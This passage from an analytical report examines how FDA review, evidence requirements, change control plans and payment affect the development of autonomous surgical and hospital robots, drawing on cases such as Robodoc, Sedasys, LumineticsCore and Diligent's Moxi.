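Other researchers define the levels differently. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts both robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence, which would probably be Level 2 by Lee and colleagues' definitions. But the laser removes tissue too quickly for any surgeon to correct it. American clinics have used such lasers under premarket approvals since the 1990s, so the FDA's record on automated surgery looks more permissive if lasers count as robots.

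### Robots authorized since 2023

The best-known newcomers, including MIRA and Versius, are still at Level 1. So are Medtronic's Hugo and an updated Versius, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 (Alexander, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, 2025).

Automation has advanced mainly in camera control and surgical planning. Heather Agler, an official in the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, gave two recent camera examples in a talk in August 2026. Moon Surgical's Maestro recognizes a surgical instrument and moves the camera to keep it centered. Software from Covidien marks where on the screen an instrument left the view (Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). Hydros, which the FDA cleared in 2024 as a successor to AquaBeam, uses AI to help plan where the water jet should cut, so it might qualify for Level 3.

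A badly aimed camera usually delays the surgeon by a few seconds, and a surgeon can correct a bad plan before the robot starts. Camera control and planning therefore let companies add autonomy where mistakes usually do little harm. One would expect roughly this pattern if proof were the main obstacle, but also if engineers were simply doing the easy things first.

### Why autonomy costs more to prove

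In the same talk, Agler warned developers that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, so a former Class II device "may require PMA". The new risks on the slides include errors the machine carries out before anyone can interrupt it, failure to adapt to unusual anatomy, and clinicians trusting the machine over their own judgment even when the machine is wrong.

With a Level 1 robot, the surgeon chooses where the instrument goes, and the surgeon's training and license are the evidence that the choice will be sound. Once software makes that choice, the company must provide evidence that the software chooses soundly, including in patients with scar tissue or unusual anatomy that a surgeon would have recognized.

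A simple calculation shows how much evidence it can take to establish that failures are rare. Suppose the sewing robot completes n operations without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the operations are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

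Thirty operations without a serious failure rule out a failure rate above roughly 10%, and 300 rule out a rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 operations without a serious failure, or about 4,700 if one occurs. Hugo's main American study had 137 patients, so even with no serious failures, it could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 2%.

The figure of 3,000 procedures is an illustration. The FDA has no general requirement for that many, and the AquaBeam trial was much smaller. The same arithmetic applies to surgeon-controlled robots, whose makers haven't ruled out rare failures in trials either. Regulators accept this uncertainty more readily for those robots because a surgeon is there to notice when something is wrong.

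The right threshold also depends on how often the failure happens without the robot. Bowel joins made by surgeons leak in several percent of patients, so it would be odd to demand a leak rate below 1 in 1,000 from software. If the surgeons' leak rate is 5% and the robot's true rate is the same, a trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of showing that the robot's rate is less than five percentage points higher. The 3,000 figure is more relevant to failures that surgeons almost never cause, such as driving a needle into a major artery.

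### Ways to need fewer patients

A company can collect much of its evidence before testing the robot on a patient. It can have the robot sew artificial bowel thousands of times on a bench, then sew living bowel in pigs. Bench tests are good at finding mechanical faults and software crashes, but worse at finding problems in situations nobody thought to include. A healthy pig is also a poor stand-in for an elderly patient with scars from three earlier operations.

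Simulation can cover more variety. The software company Kitware has a federal contract worth up to $17.5 million to build an open-source platform on which researchers can test stroke robots across a range of anatomies before clinical studies (Kitware, 2026). A working simulator can easily run a million operations, but the results are weak evidence if simulated arteries don't tear the way real ones do. Someone has to check the simulator against patients, which is hardest for rare failures.

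Automating one supervised step at a time is probably the most promising approach. Suppose a surgeon watching the sewing robot would catch nine out of ten serious errors before they hurt the patient. The robot could then make such an error in 1 operation in 100 and still harm only 1 patient in 1,000, and the company would need about 300 operations without a serious error instead of 3,000. The company would also learn from each time the surgeon stepped in, without anyone being hurt.

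The assumption that surgeons catch nine errors out of ten is the weak point. The company would have to prove that too, and people tend to watch a machine less carefully as it becomes more reliable. A supervising surgeon also can't stop an error that takes a tenth of a second.

A company with robots already in hospitals could also run new software silently during ordinary operations and compare its choices with the surgeon's. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, Intuitive reported more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, or about 3,000 every eight and a half hours. Silent testing wouldn't show what would have happened if the software had been in control, but it would turn up many of the unusual cases that a start-up with ten robots might wait years to see. If autonomy needs large amounts of evidence, Intuitive is better placed than its rivals to provide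 it.

### Robodoc

European hospitals were buying Robodoc in the 1990s, more than a decade before the FDA cleared it. At first glance, that gap makes Robodoc seem the clearest case of a regulator holding back an autonomous robot.

The European experience makes the delay easier to defend. In a German trial published in 2003, Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement with Robodoc or by hand. Surgeons had to abandon the robot and finish by hand in 13 of the 74 operations that began with it. Of the 61 patients whose operations were completed with the robot, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 in the manual group. The robot achieved better alignment and more equal leg lengths. German patients sued over muscle and nerve damage, and hospitals there largely stopped using the machine.

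A trial of 154 people was enough to reveal these problems because they were common. The rule of three describes how hard it is to rule out rare failures, but a developer whose robot fails often will find out much sooner.

Some of the trouble may have come from how surgeons exposed the bone rather than from the robot's autonomy. Robodoc also had an easier task than the sewing robot, because surgeons clamp the thigh bone in place and it keeps the shape it had on the scan. The FDA eventually cleared Robodoc through the 510(k) route, so its maker never needed premarket approval.

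### Sedasys

Johnson & Johnson did have to take Sedasys, its propofol machine, through premarket approval. The main trial enrolled 1,000 adults, about half of whom had the machine while the rest had the usual sedatives. Patients on Sedasys had smaller drops in blood oxygen and recovered faster. In 2009 the FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 2 for approval. The agency rejected the machine in 2010, then approved it in 2013 after the company appealed.

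The trial was large for a device study, but only about 500 people were on the machine. If a type of serious failure never appeared among them, the trial could rule out only rates above about 0.6%. Doctors perform millions of colonoscopies a year in the United States, so a fatal fault at a tenth of that rate could still kill thousands of people if every clinic used the machine. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, so the FDA had some reason to be cautious.

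The FDA dealt with the remaining doubt by limiting Sedasys to healthy adults and to light or moderate sedation, and by requiring an anesthesia professional to be immediately available. That last condition weakened the main reason to buy the machine, which was to avoid paying for one. Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016, citing poor sales. The FDA's conditions were probably only part of the problem, since many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation than the machine could provide, and anesthesiologists had campaigned against it.

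A developer would have clearer instructions today. The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically.

### LumineticsCore

The strongest evidence against a general FDA bias toward human control is LumineticsCore, the eye-screening software formerly called IDx-DR. It reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease, and no doctor has to check the result. Its decisions are therefore more autonomous than those of any robot in Lee and colleagues' review, yet the FDA granted its De Novo request in 2018 after about three months.

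The trial behind it enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 had analyzable results. The software identified 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. It missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

The FDA could accept this because a mistake usually does little harm. Someone the software wrongly clears can be tested again the next year, usually before losing any sight, and someone it wrongly refers loses an afternoon at a specialist's office. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye exam. The company could also measure an error rate of around 10% accurately with a few hundred patients, whereas Johnson & Johnson was trying to rule out failures too rare for its trial to detect.

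Autonomy therefore seems to raise the burden of proof most where an error can quickly cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. That risk is much more common with physical robots than with software that reads images.

### What researchers are building now

In July 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders without human help. The robot had learned partly from videos of surgeons, and it succeeded every time. The organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight clean runs are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 38%, because it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

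*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, finds no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. That claim is too strong if it includes machines such as AquaBeam, which carry out an approved plan. It was probably still right about software that interprets soft tissue and decides what to do during an operation.

In August 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, announced awards to seven teams developing autonomous robots and microbots for stroke and other conditions, through a program worth up to $175.3 million over five years. The teams are supposed to demonstrate autonomous capabilities after 24 months and fully autonomous interventions after 60, according to Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions*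 (2026). Meeting that schedule would mean going from nothing above Level 3 in Lee and colleagues' count to something like Level 5 by 2031.

Siemens Healthineers, one of the recipients, wants a robot to remove clots from the brain remotely and without direct human input, MedTech Dive reports. The company cautions that the system is still under development and may never reach the market (DAIC (2026)).

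Stroke treatment is a sensible place to try autonomy. Half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced care center, and every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability, according to ARPA-H. A robot that did somewhat worse than a specialist could still leave patients much better off than a long ambulance ride would. The FDA could reasonably accept more uncertainty about such a robot than about one that sews bowel in a hospital where surgeons are available.

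Siemens's robot falls outside the September draft for three separate reasons: it is autonomous, operates from a distance, and works through a catheter. The developers will therefore have to work out the details with reviewers case by case.

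## Updating the software after authorization

Companies usually want to keep improving a robot's software after the FDA authorizes the robot. They can make small changes on their own, but larger ones need a new submission. This rule matters most for robots that use machine learning, because their makers improve them by retraining a model on new data, and a retrained model can behave differently in situations that nobody thought to check.

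### When a change needs a new submission

The maker of a 510(k) device must file again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, whose maker generally has to file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The company first judges for itself whether a change meets the threshold. If it decides that the change is minor, it tests and records it, then releases the new version.

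Retraining the model that locates a surgical robot's instruments is harder to treat as a minor change than correcting a spelling mistake on the surgeon's screen. Even if the new version is better on average, it may fail in cases the old one handled.

Suppose a company retrains such a model every three months, and every new version needs a 510(k). At the average total time of 144 days, the next version would be ready before the FDA decided on the last one. The company would also pay about $115,000 a year in standard fees. The FDA has a faster kind of 510(k) for some changes to a company's own device, but the fee is the same. Many companies would reasonably choose to retrain less often, leaving surgeons with a model that its maker already knows how to improve.

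### The three parts of a change plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get permission for a list of future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and authorized the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. In August 2025, the FDA issued the guidance now in force, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced its December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), describes the same three parts and limits.

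Suppose a cleared surgical robot uses a model to find the tips of the instruments in the video and move the camera to follow them. The company trained the model on video from five hospitals. The model finds the tip in 96% of test frames from those hospitals but only 90% from newer customers, which have different lighting and instruments. The company wants to retrain the model on the newer hospitals' video, a change it foresaw when it wrote its plan.

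The plan begins with a description of the proposed changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The agency wants something closer to "Retrain the tracking model on video from additional hospitals, to find the tip in at least 94% of frames there while losing no more than one percentage point at the original hospitals." The description must also cover how often updates will come, whether the software will install them automatically, and whether every robot will get the same version.

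The modification protocol then sets out how the company will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

- how the company will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the people training the model
- what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the model may change
- how the company will measure performance, and what result counts as a pass
- how it will install the update, tell users about it, watch for problems and, if necessary, go back to the old version

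The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If the company compared it only with the previous version and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, performance could fall by ten points over ten updates without any update failing its test.

Keeping the test data separate matters for a similar reason. Suppose the company trains 20 new versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A company that keeps trying new versions on the same test can therefore release one that passed only by luck.

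The FDA also expects robot makers to test how new software affects the hardware. For example, a retrained model might locate the instrument more accurately in each frame, but its position estimates might jump around more between frames, which would make the camera arm shake.

In the last part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the model will work worse for some groups of patients. It then considers the changes together. For example, retraining the model and supporting a new camera might each be harmless alone but cause problems in combination.

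The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it still objects to the plan at the end of the review, it may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan. A start-up that is running out of money might well accept and deal with updates later.

### Which changes a plan can't cover

Retraining on the new hospitals' video fits the plan well. It resembles one of the FDA's examples, in which a company retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms while detecting nearly as many real emergencies. Tracking another manufacturer's instruments might also fit if the plan stated which instruments would qualify. In a similar FDA example, software that examines skin lesions may run on new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification.

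The company can still lose this permission if it changes its method. Suppose the plan requires three surgeons to mark the instrument tips in the test video, but the company can't find enough surgeons and uses a labeling program instead. Because this departs from the plan, the company will probably need a new submission even if the retrained model is excellent. If the company follows the plan but a retrained version misses the pass mark, the company must record the failure and keep that version off the market.

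Suppose the company finds that the same model, after some extra training, can also recognize the bile duct and warn the surgeon before an instrument touches it. Surgeons would probably value this more than better camera tracking, since cutting the wrong duct is one of the worst errors in gallbladder surgery. The company's plan almost certainly doesn't cover this warning. In the FDA's closest example, software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to spot collapsed lungs from the same images, with the same accuracy. The software's maker still needs a new submission because the new task wasn't in its plan.

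Putting the bile duct in the plan from the start probably wouldn't work either. By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, because it would find most such changes hard to assess in advance. The company would have to file another 510(k) for the duct warning. If it wanted the robot to stop the instrument automatically, it would also have a harder time arguing that its old predicate raised the same safety questions.

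Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission too. If a company releases a significant change outside its plan, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded and ask a court to stop sales.

The FDA will consider plans for software that keeps learning automatically or that adapts to each hospital. It advises companies to limit how far such software can change. Local adaptation has a drawback in surgery, because a surgeon who operates at two hospitals could find that the same model of robot responds differently in each.

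### The 2025 draft on the whole life of a device

A change plan covers only part of maintaining an AI-enabled device. In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. It describes what a company should document from design to use in hospitals, including where the training data came from, how the company tested the model in different patient groups, what users need to know, and how the company will detect a decline in performance.

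Performance can decline even if the software doesn't change. A hospital might buy new cameras or start operating on sicker patients, and the tracking model would receive video unlike anything in its training data. The draft encourages companies to plan for this before they sell the device.

The document is still a draft. Taylor reports that finalizing it is among the FDA's top guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends next September. Companies can use the draft to see what reviewers are likely to ask about, but its wording may change.

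### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Both documents work best for a model with a defined input and output, such as one that takes in video and outputs the position of an instrument. Generative AI can accept almost any request and may answer the same request differently each time. The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, covers medical devices that use generative AI.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page on the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate what the agency will expect in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The public comment period closed on October 19. According to Taylor, the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027. After the 2019 paper on AI updates,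 companies waited more than five years for final guidance on change plans.

The FDA paper's central proposal is to test generative AI medical devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. The agency accepts that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A company would instead give the device a broad exam, then check it in real or simulated clinical work, for example by running it silently alongside doctors or having actors play patients. One possible pass mark is a typical clinician's performance.

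Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that the exam might cover. They include staying within the device's permitted scope when users prompt it to go beyond that scope, indicating uncertainty, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. The amount of evidence needed would depend on the paper's two measures of risk, independence and potential harm. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor would count as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke without one.

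Many of these devices will depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that another company has built. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, and its maker would still have to show that it is safe. But the maker may not know what data the foundation model was trained on, or when the supplier will change it. The agency therefore suggests that suppliers could voluntarily send it confidential files describing their models. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how a gel capsule manufacturer can tell the FDA how it makes the capsules without telling the drug company that uses them. Such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical purpose, and a supplier with few medical customers has little reason to prepare one.

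The paper deals separately with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps or use other tools. Some, such as an agent that only handles paperwork, would not be medical devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA sees additional questions where an agent controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action. The proposed exam would check whether an agent notices when a tool has failed and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. The approval test is easy to apply to an agent that orders drugs, but a surgical robot that met it literally would have to ask permission constantly, because every cut is irreversible.

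The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, arguing that studies before sale can bankrupt a company and still miss problems that appear in use. It sells regulatory services to such companies and has lobbied for the idea since 2024. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

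Trading some advance review for later monitoring makes more sense for software that drafts radiology reports than for a robot. A radiologist can correct a bad draft, and the company can learn from the correction. Monitoring a surgical robot would also reveal its mistakes, but sometimes only after it had injured someone.

### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative device

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorized any device enabled by generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that on December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared a product that has a function based on a large language model. The product is from UpDoc, a company that follows up with patients between visits.

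The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative device. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. If the language model handles the conversation while ordinary rules determine the medical advice, an official could reasonably not count the device as generative. A device can also use a foundation model without generating anything open-ended. Aidoc, a radiology software company, has clearance for software that uses its foundation model CARE to flag possible findings on scans. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) includes it among the landmark clearances.

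The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is a poor way to tell whether the agency has authorized a generative AI device. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms and warns that it isn't comprehensive. In a July 2025 copy, the agency said only that it "will explore" ways to tag devices that use foundation models. It seems most likely that the FDA has authorized narrow devices that contain these models, but none that it regards as a generative AI device.

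Patients may still come across generative devices that the FDA hasn't authorized, because the agency has a pilot program that exempts some digital health products from authorization while their makers collect data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice.

### Robots that take spoken instructions

Roboticists are building general-purpose models that turn camera images and a spoken instruction into robot movement. With the same model, a robot might fold a towel, open a drawer or pick up a cup, and developers can train the model on new tasks without designing a new robot. Such a robot could be very useful in a hospital, where a nurse might ask it to fetch a blanket, hold a patient's leg while she changes a dressing, and then help the patient sit up.

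A robot that helps nurses with whatever they ask is hard for the FDA to review from the start, because the agency authorizes a device for an intended use, and such a broad use gives reviewers nothing definite to test. The maker could claim only that the robot fetches supplies, but if the robot is designed so that it can also lift a patient when a nurse asks, the FDA might infer a medical purpose from that design.

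Testing is the bigger problem. Suppose the company asks its robot to do 300 tasks, chosen at random from what nurses request, and the robot makes no serious mistakes. By the rule of three, its overall rate of serious failure is probably below 1%. Now suppose the robot always gets one kind of request dangerously wrong, and that one in every 1,000 requests is of this kind. The chance that the test included no such request is 0.999^300, or about 74%. A hospital that gave the robot 200 instructions a day would see the failure about once every five days.

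The company could test each task separately, but 50 tasks, 20 types of patient and 10 room layouts make 10,000 combinations. Running each 300 times would take three million trials. No regulator could reasonably demand that many, and the exam in the FDA's discussion paper is meant to avoid the need for them. However, that exam was designed for conversational software. Much of it tests medical knowledge and communication, which would not show whether a robot can move a patient without dropping them.

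A robot with a fixed model and one task avoids most of this. Its maker can state the intended use in a sentence, set a pass mark and write a change plan. The rules therefore favor such a robot over a general-purpose one, even if the general-purpose one would be more useful to a nurse.

Companies will probably compromise by putting a general-purpose model inside a narrow device. The model would interpret what the nurse says but could choose only from a fixed set of movements the company had tested, perhaps ten, and would reject any other request. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product in roughly this way. The robot would be easier to talk to than today's machines but would lose much of the flexibility that made the general model attractive.

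Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about the rules already affects what companies build with generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies are concentrating on functions such as administrative work until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". This is one lawyer's impression, and it concerns software. Robots may currently be limited more by the technology than by the FDA, since a general-purpose robot that sometimes drops a cup isn't ready to lift a patient.

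### How far change plans loosen the constraint

Change plans already let makers improve AI-enabled devices after authorization. This is a good defense of the present system in the case of the camera-tracking robot, whose maker can retrain the model every few months without waiting for the FDA, as long as it follows the plan.

Data on how often companies do this are scarce. The FDA's 2024 guidance mentions "strong interest" in the plans but gives no count. Researchers could count authorized plans by reading the public summaries of cleared devices, where the FDA recommends that companies describe them. This count would not show how many updates companies had made, because a company might never use its plan, and an update that follows the plan needs no new submission.

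The plans offer much less to makers of general-purpose robots. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance, and a supplier can change a foundation model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device maker can ask for a contract that keeps the old version available, but it then gives up the improvements. A plan is also least likely to cover teaching the robot new tasks, which is the main reason to use a general-purpose model. Change plans may therefore widen the advantage of single-task robots, since their makers can now improve them without filing again.

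## How companies choose which robot to build

Rules that favor single-task robots affect which robots hospitals get only if they change what companies and investors fund. Companies rarely publish those decisions, but the arithmetic behind them is fairly simple, and some founders have explained their choices in interviews or partly revealed them in securities filings.

### A calculation with invented numbers

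Suppose an investor can fund either a robot that delivers supplies around a hospital or one that lifts patients out of bed. All the figures are invented. For simplicity, the company pays the whole cost at the start and, if the robot succeeds, receives all the robot's earnings on the day sales begin. The investor discounts future money at 15% a year, so $115 next year is worth $100 today.

If a project costs C, takes t years and has a probability p of earning E, its value today is p × E / 1.15^t − C. For the delivery robot, that is 0.6 × $60 million / 1.15^2 − $15 million, or about $12 million.

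| Invented project | Cost at the start | Years | Chance of success | Earnings if it succeeds | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | $15 million | 2 | 60% | $60 million | $12 million |
| Lifting robot | $50 million | 5 | 40% | $200 million | −$10 million |
| Lifting robot, lighter review | $30 million | 3 | 40% | $200 million | $23 million |
| Lifting robot, lighter review, poor insurance payment | $30 million | 3 | 40% | $80 million | −$9 million |

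The lifting robot has much larger expected earnings than the delivery robot ($80 million against $36 million), but it loses money because the investor must invest more and wait longer. If lighter review cut the cost and time as in the third row, the lifting robot would become the more valuable project. Critics of the FDA think review is holding back ambitious healthcare robots in roughly this way.

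Most of the improvement comes from the lower cost. If the lifting robot still took five years but cost $30 million, it would be worth about $10 million. If it took three years but still cost $50 million, it would be worth only about $3 million. A smaller trial would therefore help this company more than a quicker decision.

Even with lighter review, the lifting robot in the bottom row has to earn about $114 million to break even. No company will build it if insurers won't pay enough to reach that amount, so it is hard to blame the FDA alone if the robot isn't built.

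The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the company paid $10 million at the start of each of the five years, instead of $50 million at once, the lifting robot under full review would roughly break even. Real companies spend in stages and can stop if an early test goes badly, so the table undervalues long projects. But an investor with only $30 million might reasonably prefer two projects like the delivery robot, worth about $24 million together, to one lifting robot under lighter review.

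### Hospital delivery robots

Aethon, a Pittsburgh company, has been putting robots into hospitals for more than 20 years, according to its *Mobile robots for hospital pharmacies*. The robots carry medicines, blood samples, meals and waste. None of these jobs would normally make a robot a medical device, so Aethon appears to have chosen the option in the first row of the table.

"Nobody wakes up and wants to buy a robot," Aethon's chief executive, Peter Seiff, told a panel covered by Technical.ly, because the people who control hospital budgets have a long list of other priorities. Aethon therefore works with building firms so that its robots arrive as part of a new wing or a renovation. Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, for example, acquired three of Aethon's TUG robots for a new inpatient building far from the pharmacy, according to Dartmouth Health.

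Other companies avoid the hospital's capital budget. OTSAW, a Singapore company, leases its delivery robots, and its founder told The Robot Report (2025) that customers recoup their spending in 30 days. That is a seller's claim, and returns that fast are probably not typical, since hospitals still need persuading.

Diligent Robotics, in Austin, makes Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm that fetches medicines, samples and supplies. In *Interview with Andrea Thomaz (co-founder of Diligent Robotics)* (Roberts, 2022), Thomaz explains how the company settled on deliveries. Diligent spent nine months building a prototype, then about a year with four nursing units in Texas, asking nurses what they would want such a robot to do. The company chose fetching things from distant departments over managing supplies within one because fetching saved nurses much more time.

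The obstacles Thomaz describes are practical. Hospital WiFi was so bad that Diligent had to build in a cellular backup. Hospitals also wanted to know who had taken what from the robot, so the company replaced the open bins with locked drawers and a badge reader. IEEE Spectrum's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* called bringing supplies to patients' rooms "actually very difficult" for a robot because hospitals are full of busy people.

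Thomaz doesn't mention the FDA in the interview, which is weak evidence that it didn't drive the decision. The nurses made their suggestions while looking at a prototype that couldn't lift a patient. If the founders had ruled out touching patients before they built it, we couldn't tell from the nurses' suggestions.

Avoiding the FDA did not make Diligent profitable. The company took in $9.0 million in 2025 and lost $22.7 million, according to accounts that Serve Robotics, a maker of sidewalk delivery robots, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026. Providing the service cost $10.4 million, so Diligent lost money on it even before paying for research, sales or management. For each of its roughly 100 robots, it took in about $90,000 and spent about $104,000 on direct costs.

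Diligent's losses since its founding had reached $113 million, more than seven times the hypothetical cost of the delivery robot in the table, and it had about $1 million in cash left. Serve bought it in January 2026 for $29 million, plus up to $5.3 million if it met milestones, according to *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics* (Wessling, 2026). Diligent's preferred shareholders had been entitled to about $115 million before ordinary shareholders got anything, so an investor who chose delivery robots because they seemed safe would have done badly.

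Companies that blame the FDA for steering them or others away from medicine mostly make software. Robert Kaul founded Cloud DX, a Canadian company whose software listens to coughs for signs of lung disease. Robohub's *Healthcare’s regulatory AI conundrum* (2018) repeats his complaint that the company spent two years and nearly $1 million on a quality certificate before it could file with the FDA. He asked how many investors would pay that much just to begin the process, and thought the slowness explained why companies like Google had stayed away. The FDA did not require that certificate at the time, but it had its own quality rules, which would have involved much of the same work.

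### Exoskeletons for workers and patients

Exoskeleton makers need FDA authorization to sell to patients but not to factories. Ekso Bionics, a California company, sold both a spring-loaded vest that supports workers' arms while they hold tools overhead and a motorized suit that helps people practice walking in rehabilitation clinics. The FDA cleared the suit for stroke and spinal cord injury in 2016.

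Most of Ekso's revenue came from its medical business rather than its factory business, which suggests that avoiding the FDA was not the main consideration. The comparison is imperfect because the two products are very different. The factory vest has no motors and sells for far less than the medical suit, and a factory worker who can already walk has little use for a machine that moves the legs.

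ReWalk's history is better evidence that payment can matter more than authorization. The FDA granted its De Novo request in 2014, but Medicare did not set a price for the ReWalk exoskeleton until April 2024, when it agreed to pay about $91,000. In the meantime, the Department of Veterans Affairs started providing exoskeletons to some veterans, but many other patients had to persuade an insurer case by case or pay for one themselves. The company's revenue was still under $6 million in 2022.

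An FDA restriction may have contributed to those poor sales. The agency authorized ReWalk for home use only with a specially trained companion present, so people who bought one to become more independent still needed someone with them. The machine is also slow and takes practice to use, problems that neither Medicare nor the FDA can fix.

Others in the field have also emphasized payment. Josh Caputo runs Humotech, a Pittsburgh company that works on exoskeletons and prostheses. On the same panel as Seiff, he said that patients were demanding something better but that insurance policies and other red tape stood in the way, according to Technical.ly. Humotech had to become "a different kind of company" that could support itself, partly through clinical trial contracts with the Department of Veterans Affairs, while it waited for those barriers to change. In 2018, Joel Stein, a rehabilitation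 doctor at Columbia University, said people with disabilities could be commuting in exoskeletons within a decade if society changed how it distributes and pays for such treatments, Robohub reports.

### Keeping the clinician in control

Sean Hägen, founder of the design firm BlackHägen, wrote in Machine Design's *What You Should Know About Medical Robotic Systems* (2021) that many surgical robots already use technology that could carry out a procedure autonomously, but that validating it for the FDA would be "cost-prohibitive". The maker would have to show that the robot can safely handle unpredictable events, which would take trials on the scale of drug trials, with hundreds or even thousands of patients.

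A drug company can recover the cost of trials because patients use up the drug and insurers pay for more. A robot, Hägen argued, is equipment sold to a hospital and doesn't earn enough to justify them. The robot company therefore leaves the decisions to the clinician. It has to show that the robot works and that clinicians can use it safely, but not that their judgment is sound.

Hägen's point about evidence agrees with the rule of three, but his point about earnings is weaker because robot makers sell consumables too. Intuitive, for example, earns more from instruments and accessories than from selling robots.

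If a trial of 3,000 patients cost $20,000 per patient (these figures are also invented), the total would be $60 million. A company that expected its robots to perform 100,000 operations could recover that by charging an extra $600 per operation. A start-up that expected 2,000 operations would have to charge an extra $30,000. A trial that a large company could afford could therefore ruin a small one. Hägen gives no cost figures and doesn't name a company that abandoned an autonomous robot for this reason.

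He also raises liability, writing that with the clinician in control, "the human maintains responsibility for the result". If a surgeon steers an instrument into an artery, the patient's lawyer will look first at the surgeon and the hospital, but if software does, the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. A company might keep a surgeon in charge for that reason even if the FDA would authorize an autonomous version.

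Liability can also make strict review more attractive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't give that protection. In principle, a company that feared lawsuits over an autonomous robot could have a reason to prefer premarket approval, even though it is the most expensive route to market.

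Delivery robots carry liability too, even though the FDA doesn't review them. In its annual report for 2025, Serve Robotics warns investors that an accident could lead to injuries, recalls and legal claims that its insurance doesn't cover.

The same report suggests that companies would keep humans involved even without the FDA. Serve's robots deliver food along sidewalks, and remote supervisors help them in difficult situations such as crossing intersections. Serve says that making robots safe with no human help takes "substantially more time and capital investment" than making mostly automated ones, especially for safety-critical decisions. Handling a bowel is presumably at least as hard for a robot as crossing an intersection, so companies that make surgical robots probably have the same reason to keep a human involved.

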